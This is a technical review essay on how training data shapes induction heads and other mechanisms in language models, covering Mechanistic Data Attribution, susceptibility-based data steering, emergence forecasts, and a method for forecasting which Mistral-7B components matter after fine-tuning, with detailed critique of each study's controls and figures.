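A head can attend to the right token without copying it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring the loss on every token that an induction head could predict. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in this model, six made the right token less likely, compared with two in an ordinary model. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tested a related attention measure at successive checkpoints of three models and found that it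 did not track the effect of removing the heads.

### Attributing a single head to training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (MDA), Chen and colleagues change the influence function in two ways. They replace the query's loss with a probe, a differentiable measure of what one head does, and they compute the gradients and the curvature for that head's weights alone:

I(z) = −∇ₕf · Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕL(z).

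Here z is a training sample, L(z) is its loss, f is the probe, and ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the head's weights. Hₕ is the curvature for the same weights, which they approximate with EK-FAC. A positive score means that giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head. The method has three stages:

1. The researchers choose a score to monitor, such as prefix matching, and use it to locate a head and the stretch of training in which the head forms.
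2. They compute I(z) for every training sample in that stretch.
3. They read the samples with the highest scores, delete or duplicate them, and train again.

For an induction head, the probe uses random sequences with repeated blocks. At each position where copying is possible, it measures how much the head's output directly raises the model's score for the token to copy:

f = average over sequences of Σ rₜ · u(yₜ),

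where rₜ is the head's output at position t, yₜ is the token to copy, and u(yₜ) is the vector that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for that token. This probe rewards a head only if it copies. When Chen and colleagues tried a probe based on attention alone, the samples it selected had less effect on the head.

A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Chen and colleagues treat the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on their product, and add separate scores for the value and output matrices. In their smallest model, one head has 16,384 weights, about 0.1 per cent of the total, so computing its curvature takes far less work than computing the whole model's.

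Scoring only one head misses data that help it indirectly. In the earlier example, a = 0.5 could be the strength of a previous-token head and b = 0.2 the strength of an induction head. A sample that adds 0.1 to a raises the strength of the whole mechanism, a × b, by 0.02, but the induction head's MDA score does not count this gain. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but expected the result to be noisy and to mix up the effects on the two heads. They instead scored previous-token heads separately, using the share of attention on the preceding token as the probe.

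### Deleting and duplicating the influential samples

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They trained these models from scratch because the public versions have too few checkpoints from the period when the heads form. For the 14M model's main induction head, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In some runs they deleted the selected samples by ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. They ran similar tests on the other models, using at most about a tenth of the samples in most cases.

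At all four model sizes, deletion hindered the formation of both induction heads and previous-token heads, duplication made them form sooner, and random edits of the same size had little effect. The random control matters most for duplication, because adding 100,000 samples also adds about 98 training steps.

To test whether any repetitive text would have worked, the researchers inserted other samples matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and for properties such as entropy and subject area. The samples MDA had selected still had the strongest effect. The researchers also removed the 14M model's head in each run and measured how far the correct token's score fell. The size of the drop ranked the runs in the same order as prefix matching did, so here the attention score was a fair guide to what the head did.

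However, the treated and untreated models eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores, so the edits changed how quickly the heads formed more than how strong they became.

This is partly because the top tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, so deleting them left at least half of it in place. The head's score still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. Influential samples were also spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later stages could replace those in the window. Chen and colleagues conclude that an induction head forms through steady accumulation, and that influential samples speed this up because they contain more of the relevant signal.

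All the retraining runs kept the original random seeds and data order, which makes the comparisons cleaner but also easier to pass. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested MAGIC, a trajectory-following method, on a model of 86 million parameters. It found that rankings of individual blocks of data predicted the results of retraining on the same run, but not with other seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Chen and colleagues report that their top samples overlap heavily across seeds. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the rankings agree with one another, not that they predict the results of retraining with a new seed.

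### What the influential samples look like

Many of the top samples would look like rubbish to someone cleaning a dataset. They include XML files with long encoded strings that recur almost unchanged, LaTeX, computer code, database rows, and one text that is just "Aczg" repeated. They all contain a sequence that appears once and returns later, which an induction head can predict. A team that filtered out such text to improve a corpus might unintentionally slow the formation of these heads.

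In the 14M model, the top three induction heads shared many influential samples with each other and far fewer with three other heads. The top 100,000 samples for one induction head scored about ten times lower for most non-induction heads than for the induction heads. Deleting or duplicating the samples chosen for one induction head also changed the others. MDA therefore seems to identify data for the copying mechanism in general, even though it computes scores for a single head.

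This makes it easier to predict which mechanism the data will strengthen, but harder to predict in which heads. In the 14M model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most heads moved in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose. For a model like the 160M one, a forecast that copying will get stronger could be right even if a forecast for a particular head is wrong.

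Chen and colleagues also applied MDA to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples included word lists, tables of monthly figures, and repeated templates such as slightly varied search phrases, so the repetition was often more abstract than in the 14M model. Running it on the 7B model took 384 GPU-hours, which many research groups can afford. The researchers did not retrain either model, so nobody knows whether these samples affect the models' heads. They also did no retraining in a small trial on SAE features, where the top samples for one feature in Pythia-70M contained mathematical notation.

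### Synthetic data from a smaller model

If repeated structure is what matters, a team could write new text with that structure instead of searching for existing examples. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential samples from the 14M model and used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to describe their patterns, about 900 of which were distinct. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote Python programs to generate text from these patterns, and the researchers inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 generated samples into new training runs. The table shows the induction score at the end of the window in which the head forms.

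| Model trained | Source of the patterns | Untreated | With synthetic data | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.84% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.56% |

With patterns from the 14M model, the score rose by about 0.05 at every size. This suggests a team could do the compute-heavy analysis on a small model and use the results on a larger one, at least for a mechanism as simple as copying. Loss on ordinary text and performance on factual questions did not get visibly worse. But the scores come from the end of a short window, so a head that formed a little sooner would score higher there even if it ended up no stronger.

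The last row is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues take the success of the 14M patterns as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every size. If so, patterns from the 160M model should have worked about as well, but they produced only a quarter of the gain. The difference might come from the patterns that DeepSeek-V3 happened to extract, or from chance, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which.

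In the 14M model, synthetic text worked better than natural high-influence samples in quantities up to 50,000, but natural samples worked better at 100,000. The researchers suspect that the synthetic text was too repetitive at that quantity.

### The link with in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the information in its prompt. Chen and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens. A more negative score means the model gains more from a long context. The score improved when data edits strengthened the induction heads and got worse when edits weakened them. Chen and colleagues describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that there may be hidden confounders.

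The data may be a confounder because repetitive text trains the whole model, so it could improve the use of long contexts through other parts as well as through induction heads. The experiment shows that the data changed both the induction heads and in-context learning, but not that the first change caused the second.

The measure is also narrow. Şahin and colleagues found that it mostly reflects copying, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's earlier finding that induction heads matter more for this kind of measure than for tasks with worked examples. Şahin and colleagues compared their model, which had weakened copying, with an ordinary one on 34 tasks that copying alone cannot solve, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. The ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent and their model 19.5 per cent. When none of the worked examples contained the right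 answer, the ordinary model scored 15.1 per cent and their model 22.1 per cent. Data that build induction heads can therefore improve one measure of in-context learning without improving the ability to solve tasks that require more than copying.

### Susceptibilities and their inverse

MDA starts with a head and ranks the samples that affect it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead start with a desired change inside the model and calculate which change in the data should produce it. They rely on susceptibilities, a measure that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference*.

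A susceptibility describes how a component responds to a small shift in the training data. To estimate it, the researcher draws many random settings of one head's weights near their trained values, favouring settings with low loss, and keeps the rest of the model fixed. Let φ be how far each setting raises the model's overall loss L above its trained value, and let ℓ be the loss on one particular token in its context. The head's susceptibility to that token is

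χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

This is the covariance formula of Bayesian influence functions, but it uses a measure of one head instead of the model's answer. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, then interpret the sign. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it pushes the model towards something else.

Repeating this for every head and many tokens gives a matrix, also written χ, with one row per head and one column per token. Let Δh be a list of small changes to the tokens' weights in training, and Δμ the resulting changes in each head's average φ. Apart from a constant factor,

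Δμ ≈ χ Δh.

To choose data, Wang and Murfet set a target for Δμ and solve for Δh:

Δh = χ† Δμ_target.

The symbol χ† stands for the pseudoinverse, which extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that don't have one. There are far more tokens than heads, so many changes to the data would achieve a reachable target, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest one.

A small example shows how this differs from ranking the data. Suppose adding one unit of text type P raises head 1's measure by 2 and head 2's by 1, while adding one unit of type Q raises head 1's by 1 and head 2's by 2. A team wants to raise head 1's measure by 1 and leave head 2's unchanged. A ranking by influence on head 1 would favour adding both types, which would also raise head 2's measure. The inverse gives a different answer, which is to add two-thirds of a unit of P and remove one-third of a unit of Q. Head 1's measure then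 changes by 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, and head 2's by 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

The calculation relies on a linear approximation, which may fail if two heads respond to the data in almost the same way, because changing one without the other then requires very large changes to the data. Also, φ measures how much the loss depends on the head's exact weights, not how well the head copies, so experiments would have to test whether a change in φ means stronger copying.

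### Speeding up or preventing the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues had already linked susceptibilities to copying in a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They divided the susceptibility matrix into principal components, each of which pairs a pattern in the data with a pattern across the heads. The first component explained over 95 per cent of the variation and mainly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second explained about 2 per cent or less. In all four training runs they examined, it contrasted repeated pairs of tokens with word endings in the data, and the induction circuit with the other heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) then followed the model through training and found that the repeated pairs separated from other tokens as the circuit formed.

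Because the target was a single component, Wang and Murfet only had to reweight the tokens at the induction end of the second component, rather than invert the whole matrix. They scored the tokens with the finished model, then trained new models in which the strongest induction tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models at each weight.

At weight zero, almost no induction heads formed. At weights two and four, the heads formed sooner and ended with higher prefix-matching scores than at normal weight. Models at normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at weight four often had three.

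Besides the change in copying, the heads at weight zero responded differently to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, and these models had the highest loss on ordinary text. Wang and Murfet did not apply the same weights to randomly chosen tokens, so their comparison does not separate the effect of which tokens they chose from the effect of reweighting tokens at all. Şahin and colleagues ran a control with randomly chosen tokens in their larger model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy. A model that ignored 31.7 per cent of tokens at random scored 93.5 per cent, and one that ignored the same number of tokens, all predictable by copying, scored 13.3 per cent.

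These results differ from MDA's in an important way, because here the data changed the outcome as well as the speed.

| Experiment | Model size | Change to the data | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 14M to 160M | Deleted or duplicated about a tenth of the samples while the heads formed | Slower or faster formation, with similar final scores |
| Wang and Murfet | 3M | Changed the weight of induction tokens throughout training | Almost none at weight zero, and earlier and stronger heads at higher weights |
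| Şahin and colleagues | 1B | Ignored all tokens predictable by copying throughout training | One head ever scored above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model |

The most likely reason is that the experiments removed different amounts of the copying signal. Chen and colleagues deleted whole samples for a limited time and left plenty of repetition in the rest, while the other two teams removed the signal wherever they found it. If a mechanism can be learned from many ordinary examples, deleting the most influential ones may only delay its formation. Şahin and colleagues didn't need an attribution method because they knew which tokens an induction head predicts. Attribution would be more useful for a mechanism whose training signal nobody can describe in advance.

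### Choosing between two algorithms

In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet examined whether data could determine which of two algorithms a model learns. The models classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly or incorrectly formed. One algorithm, Nested, checks that every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. The other, Equal-Count, only checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data left out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but the wrong order, so both algorithms classified all the training data correctly. Wang and Murfet then tested the models on the left-out strings. A model that uses Nested rejects these strings and scores near 1, while a model that uses Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0.

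To shift the balance between the two algorithms, Wang and Murfet used a result from Bayesian statistics. Among solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) is more probable. The LLC is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The ratio of the probabilities is roughly n raised to the power of the difference in LLC, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1. That ordinary training follows the same preference is a hypothesis. Training on the original data produced both algorithms, depending on factors such as the initial weights, so the theory can at best indicate which one becomes more common.

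To favour Nested, the data should raise Equal-Count's LLC and lower Nested's. If the two algorithms' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, the solution from the pseudoinverse is simple:

Δh ∝ χ_EqualCount − χ_Nested.

Each training string's weight increases in proportion to how much more the string raises Equal-Count's LLC than Nested's. Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 strings on models that had learned one algorithm or the other, and found two recognisable types for which this difference was large. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead, as in ")())". Both algorithms reject both types. They generated thousands of strings of each type, used them to replace some of the original incorrect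 strings, and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Intended change | Measured change in LLC | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise Nested's LLC | Nested's rose, Equal-Count's barely changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise Equal-Count's LLC | Both fell, Nested's by more | 0.497 |

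With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count, even though the added strings were consistent with both algorithms and near-misses might seem likely to teach a model to check the nesting. This result is the closest either research group came to a forecast, because the susceptibilities indicated which way the new data would push, and both the LLC and the trained models moved that way.

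The "almost equal" strings made Nested more common, as intended, but they did so by making Nested simpler instead of making Equal-Count more complex. The prediction would have looked correct if judged only by accuracy, so behaviour alone is not enough to test such forecasts. Wang and Murfet suggest that their change to the data was too large for a linear estimate.

Both experiments also required models that had already been trained. In the parentheses experiment, the researchers needed examples of each algorithm before they could measure the gap between them. In the induction circuit experiment, they had to score millions of tokens on a trained model, which took about 500 times as much computation as training it. They expect this ratio to fall as models grow, and suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. So far, researchers have measured susceptibilities on larger models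 than they have steered. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measured them on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but left inverting the measurements to future work.

### Forecasts from the training setup and the text

Induction heads are also one of the few mechanisms for which researchers have made forecasts that need no trained model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of texts in each training step) and the context size C (the length of each text in tokens). They fitted an equation for the number of steps before the heads begin to form:

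steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. When steps were converted to training tokens, predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. This correlation overstates the equation's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, so both factors appear in the predicted and the observed values.

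For the Pythia models, with 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens in each batch, the equation gives about 390 steps. In Chen and colleagues' 14M model, the sharp rise came between steps 1,200 and 2,000. That model is smaller than any Aoyama and colleagues used, so the equation may not hold for a model that small.

The equation predicts when the heads form, but not how the content of the data affects them. For that, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with controlled amounts of repetition. They varied how often a token recurs in a text (frequency) and how often the same token follows it the next time (reliability). The fitted boundary between text that builds induction heads and text that doesn't was

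reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads should need a reliability of about 0.37 to form. Reliability mattered more than frequency, and at a reliability of 0.1 the heads never formed. A team can compute frequency and reliability from the text alone before any training, so this fully qualifies as a forecast from data. But it applies to new models trained on artificial text, and knowing what to count required detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

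### What remains untested for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a base model that already has induction heads, often with scores that have levelled off, so data that would help to build a head may have little effect on one that already works. All the retraining tests described here followed models from scratch or through the period when the heads form. Nobody has used them to predict how a fine-tuning dataset will change a head in a finished base model. As *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out, the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show it next.

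Adding up MDA scores computed at the base model could supply such a prediction. Chen and colleagues did something similar for their pre-training window, where the sum was positive and the head grew as expected, but they had no second dataset with a negative sum.

Related work on fine-tuning has studied targets other than induction heads. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential SFT examples, but tracked the model's behaviour rather than its heads. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) extended MDA to refusal in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

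MDA's edits mostly changed how quickly heads formed, and the untreated models caught up over a long pre-training run. This limitation could matter less in fine-tuning, where runs are short and a team may stop one while a mechanism is still changing. Data that only speed up the change would then also affect the final model.

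## Forecasting important components from one per cent of the data

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues (not the team that traced induction heads) forecast which components of Mistral-7B would matter most for a task after SFT, then compared the forecasts with the fine-tuned model. Their method needs the base model, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a trial run on 1 per cent of the training data.

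The method builds on a suggestion in *Navigating by Old Maps*. In that study, components chosen by their gradients did much better on circuit distance, so the researchers proposed predicting future circuits from current gradients.

### From a short trial run to a forecast

The method starts from a component's attribution patching score, written as a function of the base model's weights θ:

E(θ) = (A_clean − A_corrupt) · ∂f/∂a.

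Fine-tuning changes both factors, because new weights produce new activations and new gradients of the output metric f. Let S(θ) be the gradient of E with respect to the weights, which Chen and colleagues call the sensitivity. For a small weight change Δθ,

E(θ + Δθ) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · Δθ.

This is the first-order forecast again, with the attribution score as the measure of strength. To get from a small change to a whole training run, the method has four steps:

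1. Train the base model for one epoch on a random 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate. The resulting weight change is Δθ. For the John and Mary task, which has 6,000 training examples, the trial run uses 60.
2. Compute the sensitivity at the base weights, and again at weights K times as far along the same line, θ + KΔθ.
3. Average the two sensitivities and multiply by the whole weight change:

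   E_final ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

4. Repeat this for ten random values of K, average the scores and rank the components.

The third step applies the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve as the area under a straight line between its two ends. Here the curve is the rate at which the attribution score changes as the weights move.

The sensitivity contains a second derivative that takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues replace it with the difference between two ordinary gradients, one from the trial model and one from the base model. This shortcut gave circuits closer to the fine-tuned model's than the exact second derivative did. That is surprising if the derivation explains why the method works, because the exact derivative should then give the better forecast.

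The team made forecasts at two levels. The coarser level is the component, which is one weight matrix, with each attention head's matrices counted separately. At the finer level, they ranked single weights, which they call "neurons".

### What the extrapolation computes

The trapezoidal rule corrects the error in the earlier example of two heads whose strengths multiply. After k steps, the mechanism's strength is

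m = (0.5 + 0.1k) × (0.2 + 0.1k) = 0.10 + 0.07k + 0.01k².

After k steps, the strength grows at a rate of 0.07 + 0.02k per step, which is 0.07 at the start and 0.27 after ten steps. The average of these two rates is 0.17, so the forecast gain over ten steps is 1.70 and the forecast strength is 1.80. This equals the actual strength, whereas the linear forecast was 0.80. Averaging the two rates gives an exact result here because the strength is quadratic in the number of steps, so its rate of growth is linear.

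With three heads, the rule is no longer exact. Suppose the mechanism also depends on a third head that starts at 0.4 and gains 0.1 per step. The true strength after ten steps is 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 2.52. The rule gives 3.02, which is still much closer than the linear forecast of 0.42.

The rule can also work for two heads that both start at zero, where the linear forecast stays at zero. The growth rates are 0 at the start and 0.2 after ten steps, which gives the correct strength of 1.0. But this works only if the trial run moves both heads. If the training loss depends on them only through their product, its gradient is zero for both heads at the start, so neither head moves and the trial run provides nothing to extrapolate.

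S is the gradient of E, so adding up S along the line from θ to θ + KΔθ gives exactly E(θ + KΔθ) − E(θ). For each K, the method therefore approximates the attribution scores of a model whose weights are θ + KΔθ. A team could compute those scores directly by setting the weights to θ + KΔθ and running ordinary attribution patching. In the example, this means multiplying 1.5 by 1.2. The direct version would probably take less computation, because the method already has to evaluate the extrapolated model to find its second sensitivity. Chen and colleagues did not include the direct version in their comparisons.

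The proof that the final sensitivity equals S(θ + KΔθ) uses an operator from quantum mechanics, but it doesn't need one. The derivation has already assumed that every training step changes the weights by the same Δθ, so after K steps the weights are θ + KΔθ. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends mostly on whether fine-tuning moves the weights along a straight line, and on choosing the right distance along it.

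### Whether training follows a straight line

Some evidence suggests that the direction of training can be detected early. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with that of the first. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that these experiments used image tasks, and that the error from treating several epochs as one gradient step grows with the square of the learning rate. A full epoch is also far more training than Chen and colleagues' trial run.

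The closest tests for language models come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the main direction in which each weight matrix moved over the early steps, fitted a straight line to its progress in that direction, and extended the line. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they used the first 75 of 500 steps. The extrapolated model scored 71.6 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, and the fully trained model scored 71.5 per cent.

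The weights themselves matched much less well. The cosine between the predicted and actual weight changes was 0.72 at step 100 and 0.35 at step 500, when the predicted change was 2.7 times as large as the actual one. The extrapolation therefore moved roughly the right distance in the true direction (0.35 × 2.7 ≈ 0.95), but it also moved about 2.5 times that distance in directions that the real run did not take. This error evidently did little harm to accuracy, but it might make a forecast of which components matter unreliable, because movement in the wrong directions can also change attribution scores.

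Extrapolating too far also reduces accuracy. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolated the weights linearly from steps 0 and 300, and accuracy on a mathematics contest peaked at around step 900 and then fell. When Wei and colleagues used 75 steps to extrapolate Qwen3-8B-Base to step 1,000, accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent, from 73.9 per cent before any training.

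The extrapolation distances in *Beyond Static Interpretability* are also puzzling. The main run lasts three epochs on all the data, so it has about 300 times as many steps as the trial run, at 100 times the learning rate. If the weights moved at a steady pace, K would need to be about 30,000 to reach the end of the main run. In practice, steps partly cancel, and K would need to be about 1,700 if their directions were random. Chen and colleagues use values of K between 0 and 80, so the extrapolated weights are probably still very close to the base model's.

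They also report that the part of the forecast that depends on K is at least ten times the base model's attribution score, even for the top-ranked components. Such a large change in scores over such a short distance is hard to explain, particularly on tasks the model already does fairly well. The approximations in the sensitivity may be inflating the change. Attribution patching on the extrapolated model would show whether they are.

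### Overlap with the fully fine-tuned model

The direct test used four tasks: continuing repeated sequences, choosing a pronoun, completing the John and Mary sentences, and naming the next parameter in a description of a Python function. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all of Mistral-7B's weights on each task until it scored 100 per cent, then found the 50 components with the largest causal effects. They compared this list with those from the base model, the trial model, and the forecast.

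They also ran each circuit with everything outside it switched off and compared its output with that of the fine-tuned model's circuit. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

| Task | Top-50 overlap: base | Trial | Forecast | KL: base | Trial | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
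| Repeated sequences | 22% | 18% | 28% | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Pronouns | 18% | 22% | 36% | 1.57 | 2.23 | 1.31 |
| John and Mary | 20% | 22% | 32% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| Function parameters | 24% | 22% | 28% | 1.31 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

The forecast did best on every task by both measures. It included 14 to 18 of the final 50 components, compared with 9 to 12 for the base model's circuit and 9 to 11 for the trial model's. Its lead over the better of these two was two to seven components. For single weights, the forecast had an overlap of 30 to 34 per cent, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for the base model and 18 to 20 per cent for the trial model. Its KL divergence was 1.11 to 1.21, compared with 1.27 to 1.72 for the other two.

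These overlaps are too large to be explained by chance. The rankings include more than 2,000 components, so two random lists of 50 would share at most 50 × 50 / 2,000 = 1.25 components on average. For single weights, the chance overlap is practically zero. The forecast also beat the base model's circuit, which is a more demanding comparison.

The forecast still missed 32 to 36 of the 50 components, and its circuits did not work very well. If the fine-tuned model's circuit were certain of the right answer, a divergence of 1.0 would mean the forecast circuit gave that answer a probability of 37 per cent. Under the same assumption, a circuit that split its probability equally between "he" and "she" on the pronoun task would have a divergence of 0.69, which is better than the forecast circuit's 1.31.

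These figures are less bad if measurements of the fine-tuned model's circuit are noisy, but Chen and colleagues did not report how noisy they are. If measuring this circuit twice, with different prompts, gave two lists with 25 components in common, the forecast would have found 56 to 72 per cent of the components that any forecast could be expected to find. If the two lists shared 45 components, the figure would be 31 to 40 per cent. Méloux and colleagues count the cut-off among the sources of instability, and with a cut-off at 50, components near that rank can enter or leave the list by chance.

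Chen and colleagues tested whether their forecasts were stable when they changed the random seeds, the data sample and the values of K. The correlations between the rankings of the top 50 components were at least 0.83. The forecasts are therefore fairly reproducible, but two fine-tuned models might still agree much less than two forecasts do.

The overlap also counts all 50 components equally, although the top ten accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the total estimated effect in the forecasts. A forecast that shares 14 components with the fine-tuned model might include all of the model's top ten or hardly any of them. Weighting each component by its effect would distinguish these cases, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that weighted measures might also reveal a more stable core.

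Finally, Chen and colleagues compared each forecast only with a model fine-tuned on the same task. Some of the shared components may matter for nearly any task. If so, the forecast for pronouns might match the model tuned on function parameters almost as well as it matches the one tuned on pronouns. Comparing every forecast with every fine-tuned model would show how much of the overlap depends on the dataset, and would require no further training because the four models already exist.

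### Using the forecast to guide fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also tested the forecast indirectly, by using it to decide which parts of Mistral-7B to train. In the component version, they used LoRA ranks between 1 and 32, with an average of 8, and gave higher ranks to components with higher forecasts. In the single-weight version, they trained the top 20 per cent of weights, about 1.4 billion, and froze the rest.

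The component version scored 100 per cent on both true-or-false logic and arithmetic with two- to five-digit numbers. CircuitLoRA, which chooses layers by analysing an earlier fine-tuning run, scored 97.67 and 98.60 per cent. Models tuned using the forecast also kept slightly more of their general ability, averaging 61 to 64 per cent on other benchmarks, compared with 60 to 62 for CircuitLoRA.

The team tested what the forecast contributed by replacing it with other ways of choosing what to train. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

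| Basis for choosing what to train | Logic, single weights | Logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, single weights | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.27 | 99.73 | 15.66 | 71.83 |
| Random | 88.31 | 99.64 | 43.77 | 76.41 |
| Base model | 87.49 | 99.75 | 55.83 | 83.52 |
| Trial model | 92.76 | 99.96 | 87.16 | 99.60 |
| Forecast | 98.51 | 100.00 | 98.79 | 100.00 |

Choosing from the base model's circuit was no better than random on logic, and 7 to 12 points better on arithmetic. The largest gain on arithmetic came from switching to the trial model. With LoRA, the switch raised accuracy from 83.52 to 99.60. The extrapolation added another 0.40 points with LoRA and 11.6 points with single weights.

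This is hard to reconcile with the direct test, in which the trial model's circuit was no closer to the final circuit than the base model's was. The two tests used different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a ranking can be very useful for tuning without accurately forecasting the final circuit. The trial model may simply identify components that learn the task quickly, whether or not they would have become important in an unrestricted run.

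The team also tried different ways of choosing K. For sentiment classification, the choice with the highest overlap, 34 per cent, led to 96.72 per cent accuracy after tuning. The standard average over ten values of K had a lower overlap, 29.6 per cent, but led to higher accuracy, 97.55 per cent. These differences are small, but they too give little reason to treat accuracy after tuning as a measure of how good the forecast was.

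The best evidence for the extrapolation comes from harder arithmetic problems. Chen and colleagues increased the numbers to seven digits and the calculations to six steps. Accuracy fell steeply when they chose components from the base or trial model, but much less when they used the forecast. They attribute the difference to the larger weight changes that hard tasks require, which leave the trial model further from the final one. The forecast also gave the best accuracy on five-step and six-step problems in LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, although the time to compute it grew faster than the number of parameters.

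However, the arithmetic questions may not require much arithmetic. Each offers seven options, and in one example, "What is 80 plus 29?", the wrong options are "#####", "dnfidlg", 378, 54942, 388 and 4. A model could choose 109 by estimating the size of the answer. Fine-tuning might then strengthen a mechanism for estimating sizes or for eliminating nonsense, and we could not tell which from a high score.

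The results for language tasks have a different problem, which is that they are inconsistent. In the main comparison, the forecast's accuracy is 86.31 per cent with single weights and 87.55 with LoRA, but in the ablation it is 96.31 and 97.55. The ablation figures are both exactly ten points higher, so one pair is probably a typing error. If the lower pair is right and the other rows of the ablation are correct, choosing components at random did better than the forecast, with accuracies of 95.03 and 96.86 per cent.

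### Choosing K without seeing the result

The extrapolation factor K is the weakest part of the method as a forecast. Chen and colleagues chose its range by trying values from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 and comparing each forecast with the fully fine-tuned model. On tasks that the base model could hardly do, such as logic and arithmetic, the overlap was high for any K between about 10 and 80. On the function-parameter, pronoun and John and Mary tasks, where the base model was more accurate, the best values of K were between 0 and 10.

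These last three tasks are also in the direct test. If the team used the ranges found this way, the forecast had an advantage over the base and trial models' circuits, which have no setting to adjust. Even if every range were equally good, choosing the one with the highest measured overlap would tend to select one that scored high by chance. The forecast led by only two to seven components, so this could account for a noticeable part of its lead.

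The fully fine-tuned model is also a questionable reference for arithmetic. Chen and colleagues chose it partly because they expected it to do each task well, but in the single-weight ablation, full fine-tuning scored only 15.66 per cent on arithmetic, where guessing among the seven options would score 14.3 per cent. If the arithmetic reference came from a similar model, they chose K to match the circuit of a model that had barely learned the task.

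They also trained a small network to predict K from the base model's activations. With activations from the middle or last layer, its overlap was 30 to 34 per cent on logic, sentiment and arithmetic, about the same as the average over ten values of K. With activations from the first layer, it was 24 to 28 per cent. But the training target was again the overlap with fully fine-tuned models. A team could train the network on old tasks and apply it to a new one, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing it on a task left out of its training.

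The link between K and starting accuracy may be more useful, because a team can measure starting accuracy before training. In a fair test, researchers would fix a rule for K in advance, such as 0 to 10 for tasks above a certain starting accuracy and 10 to 80 for the rest, and apply it to new tasks. They would also set K for the direct comparison before anyone analysed the fine-tuned model.

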